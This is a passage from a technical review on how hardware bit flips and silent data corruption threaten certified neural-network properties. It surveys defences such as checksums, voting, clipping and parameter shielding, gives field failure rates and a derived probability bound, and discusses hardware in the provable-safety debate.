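| One of the four highest mantissa bits | 10 of 200 |
| One of the three lowest mantissa bits | 0 of 200 |

The check caught 76% of exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. The misses are due to the threshold, which for matrices like these lets a single entry be wrong by about 13, while a typical entry has a size of around 20. A sign flip causes an error of twice the entry's size, so the check misses it if the entry's size is less than about 6.6. Roughly a quarter of the entries are that small, which is close to the 22% of sign flips that the check missed.

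A passed check therefore limits the size of any single error. A verifier could add that limit to its bounds, as Murray did for rounding, but few margins would be large enough to allow for an error more than half as large as a typical value. Real faults may be harder to catch than injected ones. Khosla cites a test by Ma and colleagues in which checksums missed the corruption on 14 of 15 production machines already known to be faulty.

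The check adds less than 0.1% to the operation count of a product of this size, but Khosla did not measure its running time. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) describes checksums as the state of the art for matrix products and says they need much less computation than running the calculation twice. In language models, the operation count probably understates the added running time, because checksums add memory accesses and, as *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out, memory speed usually limits these models. That paper proposes checking only some layers to reduce the overhead, but it also estimates the saving from operation counts.

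Checking fewer layers leaves some of the arithmetic unchecked. *ReaLM* (2025) also gives up exactness, but does so by tolerating errors that should have little effect on accuracy, to avoid needless recomputation. This is sensible for average performance, but a tolerated error can still break a certified property that holds by only a small margin.

### Three copies and a vote

Running the whole network three times and taking the majority answer can restore both parts of the premise. If a fault affects only one run, the other two give the correct answer. Each run needs its own copy of the weights, because a flip in a shared copy would corrupt all three in the same way. The vote must also be free of faults. This method roughly triples the computation and the memory needed for weights.

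Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, applied voting only to the parameters that matter most. Many networks with 8-bit weights keep their biases and some other parameters as 32-bit numbers, which one flip can change much more than an 8-bit weight. In DenseNet121, an image classifier, a median of 14 random flips among these parameters reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. BFAVerifier's fault model doesn't include such changes because BFAVerifier stores biases with as few bits as weights.

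The defence stores three copies of these parameters and takes a majority vote each time the network uses them. Abumandour flipped 32 random bits across the three copies, 1,000 times for each of six networks. Accuracy fell by at least a tenth in between 53% and 100% of the trials without the vote, and in at most 0.7% with it. In a simulation of a small device, running time rose by 0.3% on average and 1.36% at worst, and the extra copies took up to 8.2% of the model's size. The scheme doesn't protect the 8-bit weights, so it restores the premise for only a small part of $\theta$.

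### Limits on weights and neuron outputs

Abumandour also tested a limit on weights in 32-bit floating point. The program records the smallest and largest weight in the clean network. If it later reads a weight outside that range, it sets the top exponent bit to 0, which restores the exact value if that was the bit that flipped. The limit reduced the share of parameters in which some flip could lower accuracy by at least a tenth. That share fell from 65% to 0.6% in one network, and from 52% to 8% in the network where the limit worked least well. Running time rose by 2.46% on average.

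Like the interval check for Bayesian networks, this check could help a verifier. If a device stopped whenever it found a weight outside the range, the verifier would not have to consider the enormous ranges that exponent flips create.

Limits on neuron outputs instead act on the damage after it has entered the computation. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) recorded the largest output in each part of three image classifiers on 143,000 training images. During use, their "Clipper" method replaces any output beyond the recorded limits with zero, while the older "Ranger" method replaces it with the limit itself.

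Geissler and colleagues flipped ten random sign or exponent bits in the weights, which made the unprotected networks mislabel at least half of the images they had labelled correctly. With Clipper, the share was about 1% or less. A few harmful flips stay within the limits. In tests with one random flip in any bit of a weight, 0.005% to 0.02% of the images that triggered no limit still got a wrong label. Geissler and colleagues did not report running times, because these depended too much on the software framework.

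A limit taken from observed data can break a certificate without any hardware fault. In the 4-bit network's certified region, neuron 2 outputs values between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose its largest output on a sample of inputs was 1.3, and the operator used this as the limit. At the input (1.5, 1.5), the neuron's correct output of 1.5 exceeds the limit, so Clipper replaces it with zero. Both classes then score zero, and the positive margin that the verifier proved no longer holds. Geissler and colleagues confirmed that no limit was triggered in their fault-free tests, but a certified region also contains inputs that no test includes.

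The following repair is a derivation and does not appear in their paper. While proving the property, a bounding verifier calculates a range $[l_i,u_i]$ that contains every value neuron $i$ can output for inputs in $R$. Let the operator choose a lower limit no higher than $l_i$ and an upper limit no lower than $u_i$ for every neuron. In a fault-free run on an input in $R$, no output of the first layer crosses a limit, so clipping changes nothing there. The second layer then receives the same values as in the original network, and its outputs also stay within their limits. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives

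$$f_{\text{clipped}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta)\quad\text{for every } x\in R.$$

The certificate therefore still applies once the limits are added to the network. On real hardware the limits must be slightly wider to allow for rounding, and if the network has several certified regions, they must be wide enough for all of them. Verified ranges are usually wider than observed ones, so these limits would let more faults through than limits set from observed ranges. They would still stop the huge values that come from a flip in the top exponent bit.

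The argument covers only fault-free runs. In the 4-bit network, neuron 1's verified range is exactly zero, so limiting it to zero cancels the effect of the hard-to-notice flip from −3 to 5. But the two harmful flips in the output layer give class 2 the highest score everywhere in the region while both hidden neurons stay within their limits. To prove anything about faulty runs, a verifier has to model the faults and the limits together.

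### Shielding the parameters that a verifier lists

Storing extra copies of every parameter takes a lot of memory, and bit flips in most parameters are harmless. Galil and colleagues propose protecting only the sign bits that their attack ranks as most damaging, with either extra copies or ECC. Such a ranking may leave out damaging bits. In one of Rahaman and colleagues' tests, a ranking by weight size left out the layer under attack, and the language model collapsed as it would have without protection. A ranking by gradient included that layer, but in the 4-bit network it would miss the flip from −3 to 5.

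BFAVerifier's list of unresolved parameters, by contrast, includes every parameter in which a fault covered by its fault model could break the property. If the operator shields all of them and the shielding works, the property holds under such faults in any one parameter, even if BFAVerifier had refuted that claim for the unshielded network.

The ACAS Xu results suggest that this would take little memory. Even with 260 unresolved parameters, the upper end of the averages, two extra 8-bit copies of each would take 520 bytes, about 4% of the network's size. An operator who needs several properties has to shield every parameter listed for any of them. The exact solver could shorten a list by proving that some unresolved parameters are safe. Faults in two unshielded parameters could still together break the property, and shielding does not protect against faults in the arithmetic.

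Attackers who know how a protection works can choose flips that avoid it. Galil and colleagues report that their attack fully or largely bypassed the existing defences they evaluated.

### Tolerating damage and repairing it afterwards

Some methods make a network less sensitive to flips without detecting or correcting them. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, multiply each layer's weights by a constant before storing them and divide by it after reading them. If the constant is 4, a flip that changes the stored number by 1 changes the weight by only 0.25.

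Their 8-bit format stores numbers from −2 to just under 2 in fixed steps. ResNet-50 scored 72.3% without flips. With one bit in 10,000 flipped, it scored 14.4% when each layer's largest weight was stored as 1, and 68.8% when it was stored as 1.97. The scheme that Zhang and colleagues use maps each layer's largest parameter to the top of the range, so it already has most of this benefit. The floating-point version also improved accuracy, but those tests excluded flips in the top exponent bit.

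Changes to training, such as restricting the values that weights may take, can have a similar effect. According to Javaheripi and Koushanfar, such methods raise the number of flips an attacker needs but do not remove the threat, and they often reduce accuracy. None of this proves that a property still holds after a flip. A more tolerant network may well have fewer vulnerable parameters, but establishing that requires analysing the network with a verifier.

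Other methods look for damage after a flip. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) locates faults in language models, which consist of a series of blocks that each add their output to a running total. It makes one block's contribution slightly larger or smaller and measures how much the model's error changes. A damaged block produces an unusually large change. If no clean copy of the model exists, the operator switches the damaged block off.

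In a model with 3 billion parameters, one flip reduced an exam score from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the damaged block raised it to 51%. An 8-billion-parameter model fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%. The flips came from a search for the most damaging bits, so the tests don't show whether the method would find a flip that affects only a few inputs. Switching off a block also changes the function the model computes, so the model would need a new certificate.

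If a clean copy exists, the operator can compare the model with it, find the altered weights and replace them. This restored the original accuracy in every case tested. Once all the parameters equal $\theta$ again, the original certificate applies to later answers, but not to those the model gave between the flip and the repair.

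## Field failure rates and the probability that a certificate holds

The protection a certified network needs depends partly on how often bits change in ordinary service, with no attacker and no neutron beam. Operators of large computer fleets have published counts of memory errors and of processors that compute wrongly. Most of these machines use ECC, so the counts mainly record errors that it could not correct.

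### Memory errors in large fleets

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 855 days of logs from Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. Between January 2022 and May 2024, its 848 A40 and A100 graphics cards logged 32 double-bit errors, which ECC can detect but not correct. Most occurred on six cards while staff were still testing the system. The logs leave out single-bit errors because ECC corrects them automatically, so they can't be used to work out how often bits flip. They also can't include errors that ECC silently "corrected" to a wrong value.

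Cui and colleagues conclude that GPU memory is over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. Their comparison excludes 38,905 memory errors that the cards failed to contain, 99% of which came from one card. Including them would make memory look about seven times less reliable than the other hardware. One such fault continued for 17 days because no monitoring system prompted a reset. Detecting an error therefore protects a certificate only if the machine stops or someone intervenes.

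*RangeGuard* cites figures for two other fleets. Meta reported 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors during 54 days of training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 cards, an average of one every 18 hours. Huawei studied 15,000 accelerators over two years and found an average of 35 memory errors per device per month. The table gives all three rates in the same unit.

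| Fleet | Errors counted | Errors per million device-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, 848 A40 and A100 cards | 32 detected double-bit errors | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 training, 16,384 H100 cards | 72 interruptions from uncorrectable errors | 3.4 |
| Huawei, 15,000 accelerators with HBM2 memory | 35 errors per device per month | about 48,000 |

The Huawei rate is some 14,000 times the H100 rate, but the Huawei memory was not necessarily 14,000 times worse, because its figure presumably includes errors that ECC corrected, and one permanently damaged cell can produce an error every time the machine reads it. The Huawei figure is therefore closer to the rate a network would face without ECC, and the other two are closer to the rate that remains with ECC.

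Memory has also become a more prominent cause of failure as operators have fixed other problems. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists the causes of interruption in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Stacked memory on the GPUs caused 155 interruptions (22.9%), more than any other cause, while the servers' main memory caused two. Faulty GPU computation used to be the top cause but had fallen to 7.4% of interruptions after the operators fixed specific faults and began removing faulty GPUs quickly.

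The average error rate describes few machines well. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) found that the number of memory errors per machine in a large data centre follows a power law, with most machines having few errors and a small number having a great many. The more errors a machine has already had, the more likely it is to have another. Someone running a certified network can therefore expect fewer errors than the fleet average if the machine has a clean record, and many more if it has just reported several.

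### Processors that compute wrongly

Processors can also give wrong results while their memory is intact. Google's engineers have described "mercurial cores", processor cores with manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. *When the Hardware Lies* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that such a core may be right 99.99% of the time and fail only when it runs a particular instruction on particular numbers at a particular temperature. Google traced corrupted encryption keys and broken database indexes to such cores.

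Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from radiation and similar causes. It gives no time period for either figure, so the first is best read as the share of devices with a defect. An operator who runs a certified network on 1,000 devices should then expect about one to be defective, although the defect may never affect the operations the network uses.

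A defective device can serve users for weeks or months before tests find it. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance, and runs shorter tests alongside normal work. Meta's *Silent errors* (2022) reports that, within 15 days, the shorter tests found 70% of the corruptions that maintenance tests may take about six months to find. Only the maintenance tests could find the other 30%. Both percentages exclude defects that neither kind of test triggers.

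Counts of silent corruption in training runs include only the cases that somebody noticed. According to the undated web page *Silent data corruption*, Google reported such events "every week or two" during training, and Meta reported six in the 54-day Llama 3 run. Six events in 21 million card-hours is one per 3.5 million, about a twelfth of the rate of uncorrectable memory errors in the same run. In the job on 32,000 cards, 37 interruptions (5.5%) came from numerical problems or silent corruption. Staff found some of these only when they evaluated the model, and often had to investigate manually to trace them.

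The errors often change several bits at once and follow patterns, unlike single random flips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and found that wrong values were rare on average, but some were wrong by large factors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to simulate permanent faults in the circuits of an NVIDIA data-centre card. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced infinity or "not a number", so an alarm that checks only for those values would miss nearly all the corruptions. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events changed only one bit, and the wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals in memory.

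The effect of a hardware error on a certificate depends on whether the error occurs before or after verification. An error in training changes the weights and may make the model worse, but the verifier analyses the changed weights, so the certificate is as valid as any other. An error while the finished network runs violates the certificate's assumption that the machine computes $f(x;\theta)$. Meta warns that one such fault can give wrong results to thousands of users, but it publishes no count of these faults for models in service.

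### A bound for random flips

A flip rate and a verifier's list of unresolved parameters together limit the chance that random flips break a certified property. Suppose that a network starts an hour with correct weights, and that each bit is equally likely to flip. To a first approximation, the chance of losing the property within the hour is at most

(flip rate per bit) × (number of bits) × (share of bits in vulnerable parameters) × (share of flips not caught).

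The product of the first two factors is the expected number of flips in the whole network. The third factor is the fraction of those flips that hit a vulnerable parameter, and the fourth is the fraction of those that get past the protections. The fourth factor is 1 on a machine with no protection and close to 0 for isolated flips on a machine with ECC. The product of all four is the expected number of dangerous flips, and the probability of at least one can't exceed it.

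The approximation ignores the joint harm of flips in different parameters, which a one-parameter proof doesn't rule out. Let $\lambda$ be the flip rate per bit per hour, $N$ the number of bits, $v$ the vulnerable share, $u$ the share of flips not caught, and $T$ the number of hours since the program last loaded clean weights. If flips are independent, the chance of two or more uncaught flips is at most half the square of their expected number, so the complete bound is

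$$P \le u\lambda N v T+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(u\lambda N T)^2.$$

This is derived from the assumptions above and is not a published result. The second term counts every pair of flips as harmful, which is pessimistic, but a one-parameter proof does not justify a less pessimistic assumption.

An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, or 106,440 bits at 8 bits each. This example assumes that 0.5% of the parameters (67) are vulnerable, a share within the range that BFAVerifier reported as unresolved. Huawei's figure of 35 errors per device per month gives about $1.9\times10^{-13}$ flips per bit per hour, assuming that each device holds 32 gigabytes. Without protection, the expected rate is $2\times10^{-8}$ flips per hour across all the network's parameters and $10^{-10}$ flips per hour, or 0.1 FIT, across the vulnerable ones.

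It is unclear how much memory counts as one "device". For the H100 cards, *RangeGuard* gives 90 FIT per device, but 72 interruptions in 21 million card-hours come to 3,400 FIT per card, so a device is probably one of the card's roughly 40 memory chips. If Huawei's figure also referred to single chips, of one gigabyte each, the flip rate would be 32 times higher. Huawei's memory also differs from what an aircraft would carry, and radiation is stronger at altitude, so the result only illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for a real collision-avoidance system.

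The table applies the same rate to a hypothetical model with 30 billion 8-bit parameters, again with 0.5% of them vulnerable and no protection.

| Time since clean weights were loaded | ACAS Xu: flip in a vulnerable parameter | ACAS Xu: two or more flips anywhere | 30 billion parameters: flip in a vulnerable parameter | 30 billion parameters: two or more flips anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.02% | 0.1% |
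| 1 day | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.5% | 29% |
| 30 days | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 15% | nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 86% | nearly 100% |

Random flips hardly matter for the small network. If 100,000 copies ran continuously, a vulnerable parameter would flip in one of them about once every 11 years. Even after a year without a reload, pairs of flips add less than 2% to the bound.

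Reloading the weights shortens the time an altered network runs to half the interval between reloads, on average, but doesn't make vulnerable flips less frequent. The small network would spend at most about 4 parts in 10 million of its operating time with a flipped vulnerable parameter if its weights were reloaded yearly, and 5 parts in 100 billion if they were reloaded hourly. Frequent reloads also leave less time for a second flip to occur before a reload corrects the first.

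That second benefit decides the result for the large model. It averages about one flip a day, so within an hour two flips are more likely than one flip in a vulnerable parameter. The program would have to reload its weights about every 13 minutes to keep the chance of two flips below the chance of one in a vulnerable parameter. For the small network, the interval is 57 years. A proof about faults in one parameter is therefore adequate for a small network in unprotected memory, but a certified model of tens of billions of parameters would need either ECC or a theorem that covers many altered weights at once.

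With ECC, at the H100 rate and with 80 gigabytes per card, an uncorrectable error would hit the small network about $6\times10^{-13}$ times per hour and one copy of the large model about once in 90 years. A service that runs 1,000 copies of the large model would see such an error about once a month. ECC detects these errors, so they stop the program and don't produce a wrong answer. Silent memory errors must be rarer, but no fleet study here measures them. The GPUThor experiment with ECC on had one silent error for 94 detected ones. If natural faults had the same ratio, which is far from certain, the 72 errors in the Llama 3 run would imply fewer than one silent error.

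The bound is cautious, partly because it counts safe parameters that the verifier left unresolved and harmless bits in vulnerable parameters. In the 4-bit network, if ties go to class 1, 37.5% of the parameters are vulnerable, but only 9.4% of the bits do harm when flipped.

Losing the property leads to a wrong answer only if an input that the altered network handles wrongly arrives before the next reload. Suppose that such an input arrives once in 1,000 hours on average and the system reloads its weights every hour. The time between a flip and the next reload then averages half an hour, so a wrong answer is about 2,000 times less likely than losing the property. This reduction doesn't apply if someone else can choose the inputs, since an attacker could keep sending the harmful one.

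### Faults outside the bound

Independent flips are the mildest case, and *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) describes them as a lower-bound model for errors in stacked memory. The first term of the bound would still hold if the flips were somewhat correlated, because expected counts add whether or not the flips are independent. The second term holds only if two flips coincide by chance, but one fault that flips many bits can alter several weights at once. The chance of that is the rate of such faults.

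That rate can exceed every rate in the calculation for the small network. *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (2024) reports that faults affecting an entire memory chip occurred at 0.4 FIT for one manufacturer and 0.72 FIT for another. A common memory module spreads every word over eight chips, so a fault in any of them can damage the network. The eight chips have a combined rate of about 3 to 6 FIT, or 30 to 60 times the 0.1 FIT from independent flips. Such a large fault would probably crash the machine before it gave a plausible wrong answer. Smaller shared faults, such as a bad row or column, are harder to dismiss, and the vulnerable share from a one-parameter analysis doesn't measure their effect.

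Defective processors need a different calculation. Random flips can happen to any machine in any hour, but a defective core is faulty from the start or from some point in its working life. It repeats the error whenever it runs the same operation on the same numbers under the same conditions. Reloading the weights or rerunning the network on the same core doesn't help. At one device in a thousand, defects are a much larger concern for the small network than flips, because with yearly reloads its bound for random flips would take more than 1,000 years to add up to one in a thousand.

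The bound also doesn't cover flips in the program code or in the values that the network computes. The weights of an ACAS Xu network take up only 13 kilobytes, so a 13-megabyte program would expose a thousand times as many bits, even without counting the operating system. Many of those flips would cause a crash or do nothing, but no verifier lists the ones that change an answer. For flips inside the processor, the injection experiments described earlier measured rates of wrong output on test images, and those rates can't substitute for the vulnerable share.

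Field failure rates don't apply to deliberate attacks. If 0.5% of parameters are vulnerable, 99.5% of random flips miss them, but an attacker has 67 parameters to choose from. The attacker's chance of success depends on their access to the machine and on its weak memory cells, and counts of accidental errors in other fleets don't measure either of these.

### Hardware in the debate over provable safety

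AI safety researchers also dispute whether a proof can establish anything about a physical machine. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful AI should run only on hardware that checks a proof of safety before it executes a program. They call this provably compliant hardware and argue that it could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. Taken literally, the comparison is too strong for any chip in the fleets above, because a bit flip after the check could turn a permitted program into an unchecked one.

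Tegmark and Omohundro are more careful in their list of open problems. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that a key challenge is to bound the errors in this approximation and turn those bounds into limits on behaviour. The calculation for the ACAS Xu network does this on a very small scale, for one kind of fault. They also ask for formal models of tamper detection. A device could carry sensors for temperature, radiation and electromagnetic fields, and erase its cryptographic keys during an attack. They acknowledge that attackers might exploit this to disable devices.

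The best argument for their position on hardware is that a proof may take enormous effort to find, but a small program can check it on cheap, reliable hardware. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, says 300 lines of Python are enough. An operator can therefore repeat the check on several machines. If one device in a thousand is defective and the defects are independent, two devices chosen at random are both defective one time in a million, and both would still have to accept the same false proof for the error to go unnoticed. This makes the first line of the earlier three-line argument, the proof itself, very secure. The second line, that the machine goes on to compute what the proof describes, needs protection for as long as the system runs, and repeating that computation takes far more computing than repeating the check.

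Critics reply that a proof applies to a mathematical description and that nobody can be sure a particular machine fits it. Engineers used formal methods to check the design of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The check ruled out certain design errors but didn't protect against a short circuit or a defective transistor. A buyer can't easily confirm that a chip has no manufacturing defect or hidden backdoor, and someone who uses a model over the internet can't tell which machine is running it. On this view, any guarantee about a deployed system requires continuing physical inspection.

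The fleet data support the critics on this point. The defective processors that Google and Meta describe had passed their factory tests, and some defects appear only after months of use. A proof that the chip's design is correct would have held for all of these processors despite their defects.

Defenders of provable safety answer that they want to bound the probability of physical failures, limit the damage and make failures harder for an adversary to trigger. They don't expect to prevent such failures. They note that engineers already work with layers of models, each justified by the one below. They cite Rowhammer as an attack on a lower layer, since it uses the electrical behaviour of memory to break the digital model. They propose a formal model of the memory's physics, which would identify every dangerous access pattern, and software that provably never produces one.

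This would be a real advance over the current practice of patching each attack as it appears. It would also fit the plan to run only programs that carry a proof, because a hammering program would have no valid proof and could not run. But the model would be hard to get right. A proof that relied on a list of dangerous patterns derived from the GPUHammer results would have declared unsafe software safe, as GPUThor showed a year later. A model based on the physics of the cells might do better, but it would have to hold for chips that differ from one another and change with age.

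Another objection is that no level of detail is obviously the right one for modelling hardware. In a circuit diagram, power supplies never fail, so proofs are easy but leave out the failures that matter. At the level of basic physics, a proof about a whole machine is far from feasible. The bound for random flips depends heavily on this choice. Assuming independent flips gives 0.1 FIT for the small network, while including failures of whole memory chips gives several FIT. The mathematics is correct in both cases, and only field measurements could show that the simpler model omitted the larger term. A probabilistic guarantee about hardware is worth having, but its figures therefore have to come from operators, whose counts of silent errors are at best lower limits.

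No behavioural certificate of the kind discussed here appears to exist for any of the most capable language models, so there is no certified property for a flip to break and no measured vulnerable share to put into the bound. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect that to change, because they consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification. They propose having AI systems write conventional programs with proofs, and deploying those programs instead of the models. Tegmark reports that AI now succeeds at writing such programs on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

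Such a program could be much smaller than the network it replaces, so fewer bits would be exposed to flips. It would still depend on memory and processors that sometimes fail, and the methods that clear most flips in a network's weights don't apply to flips in a program's instructions.
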